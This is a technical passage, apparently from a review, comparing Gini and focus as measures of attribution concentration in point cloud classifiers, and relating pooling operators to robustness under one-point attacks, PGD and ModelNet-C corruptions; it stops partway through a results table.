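A point with a share of zero adds nothing to the sum. Entropy is 0 when one point has everything and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all shares equal 1/n. Dividing by ln n gives the normalised entropy, which lies between 0 and 1. Levi and Gilboa (2023), in *Robustifying Point Cloud Networks by Refocusing*, subtract this from 1 to define focus:

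focus = 1 − H / ln n

Focus is 0 for a fully even attribution and 1 for a single point, whatever the size of the cloud.

Gini and focus use their ranges very differently. If m of the n points share the attribution equally and the others have none, the Gini coefficient is 1 − m/n and focus is 1 − ln m / ln n. For a cloud of 1,024 points, this gives:

| Points sharing the attribution | Gini | Focus | Share of the top 10 points |
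|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 512 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 2% |
| 256 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 4% |
| 32 | 0.969 | 0.50 | 31% |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.80 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.999 | 1 | 100% |

Gini rises by 0.50 when the number of points with attribution falls from 1,024 to 512, but by only 0.03 when it falls from 32 to one. Two networks with Gini values of 0.97 and 0.99 may therefore differ greatly in how many points they rely on. Focus rises by 0.1 each time the number of points halves, so a focus of 0.10 can mean that half of the points have no attribution.

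### When the measures disagree

Two attributions can also come out in a different order depending on the measure. Take two clouds of four points:

| | Attribution A | Attribution B |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.28, 0.02 |
| Gini | **0.300** | 0.265 |
| Focus | 0.147 | **0.156** |
| Top-1 share | **0.55** | 0.35 |
| Top-2 share | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Top-3 share | 0.85 | **0.98** |

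A is more concentrated by Gini and top-1 share, but B is more concentrated by focus and top-3 share. A single point dominates in A, while B has one point with almost no attribution.

Gini and focus disagree because the Lorenz curves cross. In A, the lowest-ranked one, two and three points hold 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45 of the attribution; in B, they hold 0.02, 0.30 and 0.65. B's curve is lower on the left, the two meet in the middle, and A's curve is lower on the right. If one curve were lower throughout, the two measures would agree.

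When the curves cross, the result depends on how much weight a measure gives to each end. Moving 0.01 from B's third point to its fourth lowers Gini by 0.005 and focus by 0.017. Moving 0.01 from A's first point to its second also lowers Gini by 0.005, but lowers focus by 0.009. The effect on Gini depends on how many places apart the two points rank, whereas the effect on focus depends on the ratio of their shares, which is 14 to 1 for the pair in B and less than 4 to 1 for the pair in A. Focus therefore responds more strongly to points with almost no attribution, which are common in networks with max-pooling.

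### Criteria for a good measure

Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures of sparsity from signal processing, where a signal is sparse if most of its energy is in a few numbers. They tested each measure against six criteria, four of which come from the economist Hugh Dalton's work on income inequality. The criteria are named as if each score were a person's wealth.

| Criterion | Change to the scores | Required effect on concentration |
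|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Move part of a larger score to a smaller one, keeping their order | Falls |
| Scaling | Multiply all scores by the same positive number | None |
| Rising Tide | Add the same positive amount to all scores, if they are unequal | Falls |
| Cloning | Duplicate the whole set of scores | None |
| Bill Gates | Keep increasing one score that is already large enough | Rises |
| Babies | Add a score of zero | Rises |

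The criteria overlap, since Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure that satisfies Robin Hood and Scaling also satisfies Bill Gates. Taking the same fraction of every score except the largest and adding it to the largest is Robin Hood in reverse, so concentration rises. Multiplying all the scores by a constant can then restore the others to their original values without changing the concentration, so that only the largest score has grown.

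Of the fifteen measures, only the Gini coefficient satisfied all six criteria. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) reports that the PQ Index, a newer measure based on the ratio of two norms, also satisfies all six.

Focus satisfies every criterion in Hurley and Rickard's comparison except Cloning. The only other exception is the extreme case in which one point already has all the attribution, so focus cannot rise any further. Shannon entropy failed every criterion in that comparison, but the result does not apply to focus because their version squares the scores first, and the printed formula rises as the scores become more even, which is the wrong direction for a measure of sparsity.

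Duplicating the four points of attribution A gives two shares of 0.275 and six of 0.075. Gini stays at 0.30, but focus falls from 0.147 to 0.098. Entropy and its maximum, ln n, both rise by ln 2, so the gap between them stays the same, but focus divides that gap by the larger maximum. Levi and Gilboa divide by ln n because they want a measure that does not depend on the size of the cloud. This works only when the attribution is fully even or concentrated on a single point. When half of the points share the attribution equally, focus is 0.125 for a cloud of 256 points and 0.10 for one of 1,024.

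Hurley and Rickard accept that the Cloning criterion is debatable for some applications. This criterion makes no difference when all clouds have the same number of points, so with a fixed 1,024 points the criteria give no strong reason to prefer Gini to focus.

Sampling an object more densely resembles cloning under mean pooling, because two points that lie close together contribute about equally. Doubling the sample roughly duplicates the attributions and leaves Gini unchanged. Under max-pooling, only one point supplies each pooled feature, and many of the added points may supply none. Denser sampling then resembles Babies and raises Gini. If 512 points shared the attribution equally in both a cloud of 1,024 and a cloud of 2,048, Gini would be 0.50 for the smaller cloud and 0.75 for the larger. The measured difference between two types of pooling may therefore depend on how many points the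 clouds contain, even when both networks receive the same number.

### Where the influential points are

None of these measures depends on where the points are. Hurley and Rickard require that rearranging the scores leave the result unchanged. If ten of an airplane's 1,024 points share all the attribution equally, Gini is 0.990 and focus is 0.668, whether the ten points lie together on one wing tip or in ten different places.

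The difference can affect robustness. Random deletion removes the same share of the attribution on average in both cases, but an obstacle that hides the wing tip from the sensor removes all of the attribution in the first case and perhaps one tenth in the second.

A variance weighted by attribution does take location into account. If xᵢ is the position of point i, the weighted centre c and the spatial spread V are

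c = Σ pᵢ xᵢ

V = Σ pᵢ ‖xᵢ − c‖²

If all ten points lie within 0.05 of their centre on one wing tip, V is at most 0.0025. If five lie on each of two wing tips that are 2 units apart, V is about 1, the highest possible value for an object that fits inside a ball of radius 1. Dividing V by the variance of the whole cloud adjusts for differences in shape, since a long object has a larger variance than a compact one. Attribution on two opposite wing tips has a larger V than attribution spread evenly over the whole airplane, so V is useful alongside Gini or focus but cannot replace them.

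*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) uses another measure, total variation, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the attributions of adjacent pixels. It is low for a smooth map and high for one with isolated spikes. For a point cloud, one could sum the differences in attribution between each point and its nearest neighbours.

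Erion and colleagues trained an image classifier with a penalty on the total variation of its attributions, which is how much they vary from place to place. Gini and focus do not measure this variation. On very noisy images, the classifier's accuracy was more than double that of the ordinary network, although its accuracy on clean images fell from 93% to 85%.

### How much depends on the attribution method

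Recent work on images shows how strongly the choice of method affects concentration. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) compared six methods on the same trained networks. The paper's own method, ERIG, divides the change in the network's output among the pixels at each step of the path, and a temperature setting controls how evenly. IDGI weights pixels by their squared gradients. Blur IG starts from a blurred image, Guided IG chooses a path through pixels with small gradients, and SmoothGrad averages the gradients of noisy copies.

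The table gives the results for ResNet101, a convolutional network, and EVA-02, a transformer. The focus column is one minus the published normalised entropy.

| Method | Gini, ResNet101 | Focus, ResNet101 | Gini, EVA-02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.600 | 0.003 | 0.578 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.699 | 0.002 | 0.650 |
| Blur IG | 0.730 | 0.002 | 0.703 |
| ERIG | 0.747 | 0.125 | 0.798 |
| Guided IG | 0.804 | 0.002 | 0.792 |
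| IDGI | 0.835 | 0.109 | 0.886 |

On ResNet101, changing the attribution method changes Gini by up to 0.23, while the six networks in the study differ by only 0.10 with IG. The method can also change the order of the networks: ResNet101's attribution is more concentrated than EVA-02's with IG, but less concentrated with IDGI and ERIG. A claim that one network spreads its attribution more widely than another may therefore be true only for some methods.

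The measures also rank the methods differently. Guided IG has the second-highest Gini on ResNet101 but the lowest focus, and SmoothGrad has the lowest Gini but the third-highest focus. Myana and colleagues explain part of this by the shape of the maps. IDGI puts much of its attribution on a few extreme pixels, which raises Gini. ERIG's maps lack such peaks but have little background noise, which lowers entropy.

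Another part comes from how they prepared the data, because they calculated Gini from the map as displayed and entropy from a greyscale version with 256 levels. The two sets of values must be very different, since a 224 × 224-pixel map with the normalised entropy reported for IG on ResNet101 could have a Gini of at most about 0.13. If the greyscale version shows zero attribution as mid-grey, it effectively adds a constant to every pixel, which lowers concentration by the Rising Tide criterion. The table is therefore good evidence that preparation and method affect the result, but weaker evidence of how often Gini and focus disagree on the same values.

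A map can be more concentrated without being more faithful. In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) tested four gradient methods on handwritten digits placed over photographs. The plain gradient had the highest Gini (0.627) but the lowest scores for faithfulness and for finding the digit. FusionGrad, which averages over noise in both the image and the network's weights, had the best scores for both, with a Gini of 0.572.

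Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, found a similar result with an IG variant that follows a path through the network's predicted probabilities. Without a term that favours smooth changes to the image, its attribution maps were sparser but did worse on most insertion and deletion tests. They use Gini only to describe the maps, which is safer than treating a high value as a sign that a map is good.

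### Comparing models fairly

A comparison between two classifiers should use the same attribution method with the same settings. Martino and Tschiatschek point out that the result of IG depends on the baseline, the path and the number of steps.

A baseline at the origin favours outer points, and how much this affects concentration depends on the object's shape. Suppose the average outward gradient is the same for every point, so that each attribution is proportional to the point's distance from the origin. Points on a sphere around the origin are all equally distant, so the Gini of their attributions is 0. For points spread evenly along a thin rod with its middle at the origin, it is about 0.33. The rod's higher value comes entirely from its shape and the choice of baseline, but it could be mistaken for evidence that the classifier relies more on certain points.

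The same baseline can affect models differently. When Myana and colleagues replaced ERIG's black baseline image with Gaussian noise, the overlap between the map and the object fell by about three quarters on EVA-02 but by only 2% on ResNet101. They did not report Gini for this test. Repeating a comparison with several baselines would show whether the result depends on the choice of baseline. Erion and colleagues instead average IG over many baselines taken from the training data. For point clouds, this again requires a way to pair the points of two unordered sets.

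The three coordinate scores of each point also need to be combined the same way in every model. Suppose one point has the scores (3, −3, 0) and another has (1, 1, 1). Adding the scores gives 0 and 3, so the second point has the entire total and the Gini coefficient is 0.50, the maximum for two points. Adding the absolute values instead gives 6 and 3, so the first point has the larger share and the Gini coefficient is 0.17.

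The Gini index also depends on how the analyst treats negative attributions. For four points with attributions of 4, −4, 1 and 1, it is 0.30 if calculated from absolute values. If the analyst sets the negative attribution to zero to measure only support for the category, it rises to 0.50.

The comparison should also use the same objects for every model, with the same clouds and the same number of points. Levi and Gilboa observed that objects with flat areas and some symmetry around the centre tend to have low focus, so a different mix of objects can change the same network's average. Tan and Kotthaus scored each network only on the objects it classified correctly. Their versions of PointNet had accuracies between 74.5% and 87.1%, so the averages cover different sets of objects, and the least accurate version may have been scored on easier ones. Using only the objects that all versions classify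 correctly would avoid this.

For point clouds, the Gini coefficient has to be computed for each object before any averaging. Erion and colleagues average the absolute attributions over a dataset before computing it, which makes sense for their medical data because each feature means the same thing for every patient. If one patient's attribution is entirely on the first of two features and another's is entirely on the second, each has a Gini coefficient of 0.50, but their average has a Gini coefficient of 0. The hundredth point of one chair has no relation to the hundredth point of another, so averaging attributions over objects would make almost any network's attribution look widely spread.

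The two main lines of work on concentration and robustness in point cloud networks use different attribution methods and different concentration measures. Tan and Kotthaus calculate Gini from absolute IG attributions, while Levi and Gilboa calculate focus from the number of pooled features that each point supplies. Levi and Gilboa's counts are never negative, need no baseline and give one number per point, but they leave out everything that happens after pooling. The same network could have a Gini of 0.9 under the first approach and a focus of 0.2 under the second.

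## Pooling, attribution spread and resistance to changes in a single point

Much of the case for spread-out attribution comes from one experiment on PointNet. Tan and Kotthaus replaced the maximum in the network's last pooling step with a mean, a median or a sum. They attacked the original network and the three variants with their One Point Attack, which moves only the point with the highest Integrated Gradients (IG) value, and calculated the Gini coefficient of each version's IG attributions.

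| Pooling | Accuracy | One-point success | Hausdorff distance | Gini | Points with positive attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 87.1% | 98.7% | 0.845 or 0.864 | 0.91 | 397 |
| Mean | 83.8% | 44.8% | 2.96 | 0.53 | 719 |
| Median | 74.5% | 0.9% | 0.096 | 0.57 | 548 |
| Sum | 76.7% | 16.7% | 2.53 | 0.49 | 868 |

Tan and Kotthaus hypothesise that a network that bases its prediction on more points depends less on each one, so damage to a single point matters less. They treat median-pooling as an exception because the median is insensitive to extreme values.

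### How strong the association is

Tan and Kotthaus give no correlation between Gini and attack success, but the Pearson correlation calculated from their figures is about 0.87. It depends almost entirely on the max-pooling network, whose Gini is 0.34 above the next highest. The other three networks have Gini values within 0.08 of each other and attack success rates from 0.9% to 44.8%. Among these three the correlation is about −0.36, so the networks with higher Gini values were, if anything, harder to fool.

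Across all four networks, the rank correlation between concentration and vulnerability is 0.4. The networks rank maximum, median, mean, sum from most to least concentrated, and maximum, mean, sum, median from most to least vulnerable. Nine of the 24 possible vulnerability orders would match the Gini order at least this well, so chance could easily produce the agreement.

Other measures of spread don't explain the networks' vulnerability any better. The number of points with positive attribution and the number in the top 20% of the attribution both rank the networks in the same order as Gini. The latter averages 1.5 points with max pooling, 2.4 with median, 6.7 with mean and 11.9 with sum. The most and least vulnerable networks are close together on this measure.

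### What one point can do to each operator

Pooling treats each feature separately, so a single feature is enough to show how the operators differ. Suppose five points have the values 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8, and an attacker can change one of them.

| Operator | Original values | 1 becomes 101 | 1 becomes 1,001 | 8 becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 8 | 101 | 1,001 | 5 |
| Mean | 4 | 24 | 204 | 2.4 |
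| Median | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Sum | 20 | 120 | 1,020 | 12 |

Changing one value can raise the maximum without limit but can lower it only to the next-highest value. The mean of the five values moves by one fifth of the change, and in a cloud of 1,024 points it moves by 1/1,024 of the change. The median can move only as far as a neighbouring value, so here it stays between 2 and 5. In a large cloud, the neighbouring values are usually much closer together. To move the median without limit, an attacker would have to change three of the five values, or about half of a large cloud.

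This explains the result that the spread hypothesis cannot. The Gini coefficient measures how attribution is divided among the points of the original object, but the attack's success depends on how much a point can affect the prediction after it has moved. Median-pooling limits that effect even if the prediction relies heavily on a few points in their original positions.

The limit applies to each of PointNet's 1,024 pooled features, and one point can shift many of them slightly, so a few objects may still be vulnerable. At 74.5% accuracy, about 745 of the 1,000 sampled objects would be eligible for the attack, and a 0.9% success rate would mean that it succeeded on about seven of them. The average distance of 0.096 fits objects that were already close to another category.

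Mean-pooling reduces a point's influence but does not cap it. In PointNet, features can keep growing as a point moves away from the object, so an attacker can offset the factor of 1/1,024 by moving the point farther. The point moved more than three times as far with mean-pooling as with max-pooling. The attack had no distance limit, and adding one would probably lower the 44.8% success rate.

Nikolentzos and Skianis (2025), in *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks*, put these differences into a theorem. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. If the input is a set of M feature vectors, and the size of a change is the sum of the distances that the vectors move, the constants are

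mean: 1/M, sum: 1, maximum: 1

If one of 1,000 vectors moves by 10, the pooled mean moves by at most 0.01, while the pooled sum or maximum can move by 10. The median was not analysed.

They also tested small networks on ModelNet40 by taking the point farthest from the origin in the whole collection and adding it to every test cloud. Accuracy fell by 20.1 percentage points with max-pooling and by 2.0 with mean-pooling. They had not optimised this point against either network, so the difference does not depend on how well an attack's search works.

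### Why the sum and the mean differ

With 1,024 points per object, the sum is 1,024 times the mean. Dividing the next layer's weights by 1,024 would therefore make a sum-pooling network give exactly the same answers as a mean-pooling network with the original weights. One point also has the same relative influence on both, so in the example, raising a value from 1 to 101 multiplies both the sum and the mean by six. Yet the attack fooled the mean version of PointNet on 44.8% of objects and the sum version on 16.7%.

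The cause must therefore lie in training. Larger pooled values can change how quickly the weights adjust and which solution training reaches, and the sum version's lower accuracy suggests that it reached a worse one. Chance may also play a part, since the published results include only one value for each operator and do not show how much accuracy varies between training runs. In the PointNet that Sun and colleagues used, batch normalisation rescales the output of the first layer after pooling, which would cancel the factor of 1,024 almost completely. If Tan and Kotthaus's version has the same step, chance is the most likely explanation for the gap.

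The sum version has a slightly lower Gini (0.49 against 0.53), so this pair seems to support the spread hypothesis. But the two operators can represent the same functions and still differ by 28 percentage points in attack success, so the 0.04 difference in Gini is hardly needed to explain that gap.

### Lost accuracy and attack settings

All three replacements lowered the classifier's accuracy, by 3.3 to 12.6 percentage points. Clean accuracy also predicts attack success better than Gini does, with a Pearson correlation of about 0.95, and the four networks rank in the same order on both clean accuracy and attack success. A less accurate network may respond less to any change in its input, including both adversarial changes and the differences that distinguish a desk from a table.

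The attacks on the less accurate versions may also have involved objects that were easier to classify, but this cannot explain the gap between max and median pooling. If the published accuracies apply to the attacked sample, both networks classify at least 61.6 of every 100 objects correctly. Under attack, the max-pooling network classifies only about one object per 100 correctly, while the median-pooling network loses fewer than one correct answer per 100. The median version is therefore clearly more resistant on the objects that both recognise.

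The gap between the mean and the sum is less certain. If the attack fools the mean version on all the objects that the sum version misclassifies, the gap on the remaining objects could shrink to less than ten percentage points. More precise accuracies would help. The accuracies given for the maximum and the mean are identical to those in Qi and colleagues' 2016 comparison, so Tan and Kotthaus may have taken them from there instead of measuring them on the networks they attacked.

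The attack settings may also have suited max-pooling better than the other operators. Tan and Kotthaus chose the step size and amount of random noise that worked best on ordinary PointNet, then kept the same settings for the other versions. Tuning the settings separately for each operator might have raised the other three success rates.

### Adversarial training with fixed pooling

An attacker who can move every point slightly does not need a single extreme value. If all five values in the example rise by 1, the maximum, mean and median each rise by 1, so the median's resistance to outliers gives no protection.

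Sun and colleagues tested pooling operators under this kind of attack in their study of adversarial training. They used PointNet without its alignment networks, along with two related designs, DeepSets and DSS, which mix information from the whole cloud into each point's features. They trained with seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) and tested with 200, with a limit of 0.05 per coordinate.

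| Pooling | PointNet, clean | PointNet, attacked | DeepSets, attacked | DSS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% | 11.0% | 9.3% |
| Maximum | 80.5% | 16.1% | 21.8% | 21.5% |
| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% | 24.8% | 25.3% |

Median-pooling, which is almost immune to the One Point Attack, did worst in all three networks. But it had the highest clean accuracy in all three, so the poor accuracy that Tan and Kotthaus found is not inherent to median-pooling.

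Sun and colleagues attribute the result to how slowly the loss rises when median-pooling is attacked. Adversarial training needs damaging examples to learn from, and seven attack steps are too few to find them. The test results fit this explanation. Against a single gradient step, the median version of PointNet scored 77.6%, the highest of the nine operators compared. In a separate experiment with 20 training steps, its accuracy was still falling after 1,000 attack steps, while that of the other versions usually levelled off after 200.

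The same slowness may have helped median-pooling against the One Point Attack. Only the middle of the ranking determines each pooled feature, so a point that leaves the middle no longer receives a gradient to guide the search. Some of the failed attacks may have missed a position that would have worked. A single point has only three coordinates, so one could check this without gradients by trying 8,000 positions on a 20 × 20 × 20 grid. Tan and Kotthaus report no such search. Because a single point can move the median only a limited amount, a large rise in the success rate is unlikely but possible.

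Sun and colleagues attribute max-pooling's weakness to the training signal. Each pooled feature sends a gradient back to only one point, so the network learns nothing about that feature from the other 1,023. Sum-pooling sends a gradient to every point but gives them all the same weight, which makes it harder to tell categories apart.

The results for the sum and the maximum agree with the spread hypothesis, since the sum had the lower Gini in Tan and Kotthaus's experiment and was more robust here. The median again does not fit the hypothesis. It was much more robust than expected from its Gini when one point moved, but much less robust when all points could move. However, Sun and colleagues did not measure attributions, and adversarial training may have changed how concentrated they were.

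### Pooling that learns its weights

Sun and colleagues also tested operators with trainable parts. Attention-based pooling calculates a weight for each point from its features and then adds up the weighted features. Sorting-based pooling ranks the values of each feature and decides what to do with each rank. FSPool, the simplest version, multiplies each rank by a learned weight:

g = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

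where v₁ is the largest value and vₙ the smallest. With the example sorted as 8, 5, 4, 2, 1, the weights (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) give the maximum, (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) the median and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) the sum. The weights (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0) ignore both extremes and average the rest, which gives 3.67. Training can therefore choose how much influence an extreme value has, separately for each feature.

SoftPool keeps the 32 highest-ranked points for each of only eight features and combines them with a convolutional layer. DeepSym, which Sun and colleagues designed themselves, sends each sorted list through a five-layer network shared by all features. The results in the table come from the same training and attack as before.

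| Pooling | Type | PointNet, clean | PointNet, attacked | DeepSets, attacked | DSS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATT | Attention | 73.5% | 22.1% | 23.2% | 23.9% |
| ATT-GATE | Attention | 75.1% | 23.2% | 24.8% | 26.1% |
| PMA | Attention | 73.9% | 25.4% | 20.9% | 23.9% |
| FSPool | Sorting | 82.8% | 29.8% | 25.3% | 26.1% |
| SoftPool | Sorting | 79.8% | 30.1% | 24.9% | 26.5% |
| DeepSym | Sorting | 82.7% | 33.6% | 26.9% | 31.4% |

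Attention did about as well as the plain sum. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the simpler versions giving each point one weight for all its features, although a point may matter for one feature and not for another. Attention pooling also has a theoretical weakness. Nikolentzos and Skianis prove that it can lack a Lipschitz constant under all three distances they studied. When one point changes, the weights of all the others can change too.

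The sorting-based operators improved on max-pooling in every network, and on PointNet they kept most or all of its clean accuracy. Extra parameters do not explain the improvement. The ATT-GATE and FSPool versions of PointNet both have about 1.86 million parameters, but FSPool's accuracy under attack was 6.6 percentage points higher. SoftPool did slightly better than FSPool with only 0.36 million.

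The gap widened when training used 20 attack steps per batch instead of seven. PointNet with DeepSym then reached 47.0% accuracy under the 200-step attack, compared with 40.5% for SoftPool and 18.5% for max-pooling. The seven-step DeepSym version kept at least 72.1% accuracy under black-box attacks, compared with 33.6% under PGD. PGD uses the model's gradients, so it should do more damage than black-box attacks if those gradients are usable. DeepSym raised PointNet's running time from 2.21 to 3.10 milliseconds per object.

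### Mean against maximum when all points move

The mean's advantage over the maximum is also less general than the one-point results suggest. In a test on film reviews, Nikolentzos and Skianis added noise to every word vector, and accuracy fell by 13.6 percentage points with mean-pooling but 4.8 with max-pooling. The noise in each coordinate lay between 0 and 0.2, so on average it shifted all the vectors in the same direction and averaging could not cancel it. Noise centred on zero might give a different result, and text classifiers may not behave like point cloud classifiers.

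*Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021) compares the two operators on PointNet using the verifier 3DCertify. For each correctly classified object, the verifier tries to prove that no shift of up to 0.01 per coordinate can change the predicted class. The table gives the results for a random sample of 100 test objects, each represented by 256 points.

| Training | Maximum: accuracy | Maximum: proven robust | Mean: accuracy | Mean: proven robust |
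|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.1% | 0.0% | 84.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 85.6% | 3.2% | 80.7% | 43.7% |
| Provable | 79.1% | 84.7% | 72.6% | 76.7% |

After adversarial training, mean-pooling looks far better than max-pooling, but part of its lead comes from the verifier. The verifier can represent a mean exactly but can only loosely bound a maximum over many points, so it fails to prove some max-pooling cases that are safe. Provable training calculates the range of values each unit could take under attack and trains the network to classify correctly throughout that range. With this training, max-pooling led in both accuracy and proven robustness, so the ranking of the two operators depends on the training method even when the attack stays the same.

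### Many outliers and newer networks

The median's protection also weakens as the number of changed points grows. Mukhaimar, Tennakoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Pooling through the Data Mode*, added scattered outliers to ModelNet40 objects, numbering up to 50% of the original points. They found that neither the mean nor the median removed the outliers' effect on PointNet. Their alternative divides the range of each feature into 70 bins and returns the position of the bin with the most values, so an outlier adds only one to a bin's count, however extreme it is. This version correctly classified 84% of clean objects and about 70% of those with the most outliers, while the max-pooling version correctly classified 87% of clean objects.

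The same operator did much less for DGCNN, whose accuracy fell from 84% to 39% with the outliers. DGCNN mixes the features of neighbouring points before the last pooling step, so an outlier can affect many of the values the operator receives. When Mukhaimar and colleagues restricted neighbours to a fixed radius, accuracy with outliers rose to 51%, and a version with only two convolution layers reached 70%. A robust last pooling step is therefore not enough if earlier layers spread an outlier's effect to other points.

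Tan and Kotthaus found that PointNet++, DGCNN and PointMLP strongly resisted adversarial clouds made for PointNet. They argue that mixing neighbours makes these networks more robust by distributing each point's contribution over its neighbours. This argument is relevant to the spread hypothesis, but they do not report Gini values for the three networks. Direct one-point attacks still fooled both PointNet++ and DGCNN on more than 90% of objects, so resisting transferred examples better did not make them more resistant to an attacker with the weights.

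*Beyond Defenses* (2026) still names max-pooling's dependence on a few critical points as a reason point cloud classifiers are vulnerable. However, experiments that swap the pooling operator have mostly used PointNet and similarly simple networks, and no comparable four-way test on PointMLP or a point transformer appears to have been published. Such a test would need several training runs per operator, an attack tuned to each version, and attributions measured on the same objects. It should also include one-point and all-point attacks, because the results for median pooling show that a network can resist one type and still be vulnerable to the other.

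## Focus under corruption and the removal of influential points

In the study that introduced focus, Levi and Gilboa (2023, revised 2024) kept the network fixed and changed the objects, whereas the pooling experiments compared different networks on the same objects. They measured how focus shifts when noise, stray points or missing parts damage a cloud, and then tested whether removing the most influential points restores accuracy.

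### ModelNet-C and the corruption error

*Benchmarking and Analyzing Point Cloud Classification under Corruptions* (Ren, Pan and Liu, 2022) introduced ModelNet-C, a benchmark made by corrupting the ModelNet40 test objects in seven ways, each at five levels of severity. The accuracies in the table are averages over the five levels. On clean objects, DGCNN scored 92.6% and PointNet 90.7%.

| Corruption | Change to the cloud | Mildest to most severe | DGCNN | PointNet |
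|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Stretch or shrink each axis at random | Factor of up to 1.6 to 2.0 | 90.6% | 88.1% |
| Rotate | Turn the object about each axis | Up to 6° to 30° | 78.5% | 59.1% |
| Jitter | Add Gaussian noise to the coordinates | Standard deviation 0.01 to 0.05 | 68.4% | 79.7% |
| Drop global | Delete points at random | 25% to 75% of points | 75.2% | 87.6% |
| Drop local | Delete one to eight clusters | 100 to 500 points | 79.3% | 77.8% |
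| Add global | Add random points inside the unit sphere | 10 to 50 points | 70.5% | 12.1% |
| Add local | Add one to eight clusters around points of the object | 100 to 500 points | 72.5% | 56.2% |

PointNet tolerates random deletion better than DGCNN does, but a few dozen stray points are enough to ruin its predictions. Both results fit the earlier account of max-pooling, in which other points can often replace a missing one, but a stray point can set the maximum for many features.

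The seven corruptions are not equally hard, so Ren and colleagues scale each result by DGCNN's error. For corruption i,

CEᵢ = (sum of the classifier's error rates over the five levels) / (sum of DGCNN's error rates over the same levels)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the seven corruption errors. Lower is better, and DGCNN scores 1.000 by definition. With added global outliers, PointNet's error rate is 87.9% and DGCNN's is 29.5%, so PointNet's corruption error is 2.98. With random deletion, PointNet's corruption error is only 0.50. PointNet's mCE of 1.422 was the worst of the ten architectures compared.

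Dividing by DGCNN's error gives some corruptions more influence on mCE than others. One percentage point of accuracy changes the corruption error by 0.11 for scaling, where DGCNN rarely fails, but by only 0.03 for jitter. Still, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy on the real scans of ScanObjectNN correlated strongly with mCE and hardly at all with accuracy on clean ModelNet40 objects.

### Over-focused and under-focused inputs

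Levi and Gilboa compare the focus of each new cloud with the values the network produced on its training data. If those values have mean μ and standard deviation σ, a cloud X with focus f(X) is

over-focused if f(X) ≥ μ + ασ

under-focused if f(X) ≤ μ − βσ

where α and β are adjustable. Suppose that μ is 0.20, σ is 0.02, and α and β are both 1. A cloud with a focus of 0.25 is then over-focused and one with 0.15 is under-focused. For another network with a mean of 0.30, both would be under-focused.

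On ModelNet-C, outliers mostly raised DGCNN's focus and missing points lowered it. Accuracy fell when focus was above or below its normal range. Focus was also higher for real scans in ScanObjectNN when the objects included background points.

An invented example shows how max-pooling can produce this pattern. The network in it has 1,024 pooled features, and focus depends on how many of these each point supplies.

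| Cloud | Points | Division of the pooled features | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1,024 | 400 points share them equally | 0.14 |
| Three quarters deleted | 256 | 200 points share them equally | 0.04 |
| Outliers added | 1,044 | 20 outliers share half, 400 other points share the rest | 0.25 |

The outliers raise focus because they supply features that would otherwise come from the object's own points. Deletion lowers it because the same number of features is spread over fewer points, so nearly every point supplies some. Low focus can therefore result from a small cloud alone, even when the network still relies on the same parts of the object.

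The drop in accuracy on under-focused clouds matters for the spread hypothesis because, if concentration itself were harmful, the network should do best on clouds whose influence is spread most evenly. Levi and Gilboa's results instead suggest that errors are more likely when a cloud's focus differs from that of the training data in either direction. This does not contradict Tan and Kotthaus, who compared the average concentration of different networks. A network could have high focus on all its training objects and still classify new ones well if their focus is similar.

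Unusual focus has limits as a warning of misclassification. If focus is roughly normally distributed and α and β are both 1, about a third of undamaged objects fall outside the range. The most heavily damaged clouds also tend to have the most unusual focus, so severe damage could cause both the shift in focus and the errors. Comparing correctly and incorrectly classified clouds with the same type and level of corruption could show whether unusual focus is linked to errors independently of severity.

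### Refocusing step by step

Levi and Gilboa's remedy, refocusing, removes the points with the most influence and classifies what is left:

1. Run the network on the complete cloud and count how many pooled features each point supplies.
2. Calculate the focus f from these counts.
3. Keep the (1 − f)N points with the lowest counts, rounded down, where N is the number of points.
4. Run the same network on the remaining points and return its answer.

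With f = 0.2 and N = 1,024, step 3 keeps 819 points and discards 205. For the three clouds in the invented example, it keeps 885, 244 and 779 points. The cloud with outliers loses the most points (265, including all 20 outliers), while the thinned cloud loses 12.

The network needs special training to recognise objects without the points it would otherwise rely on most. For each training object, the procedure picks a random number between 256 and 1,024, keeps that many of the least influential points, and trains the network on them.

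A network can classify clean objects without their influential points. Levi and Gilboa trained and tested one network on the 600 least influential points of each cloud and another on the 600 most influential.

| Points used | Clean objects | Added global outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 600 least influential | 91.0% | 90.3% |
| 600 most influential | 91.1% | 43.2% |

In a clean cloud of 1,024 points, the two selections share 176 points, so they are not completely separate. Even so, the results suggest that many points carry enough of the shape for classification, and that a high count does not make a point necessary. When the cloud contains outliers, the selection of influential points tends to keep them, even though they do not belong to the object.

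### Results on corrupted clouds

Refocusing lowered DGCNN's mean corruption error (mCE) from 1.000 to 0.688. Levi and Gilboa's detailed results label the refocusing accuracies as corruption errors. Converting these values from accuracies to mCE with Ren and colleagues' formula gives the same 0.688, which confirms the mislabelling.

| Corruption | DGCNN | DGCNN with refocusing | Corruption error |
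|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 90.6% | 89.6% | 1.11 |
| Rotate | 78.5% | 77.9% | 1.03 |
| Jitter | 68.4% | 86.8% | 0.42 |
| Drop global | 75.2% | 89.1% | 0.44 |
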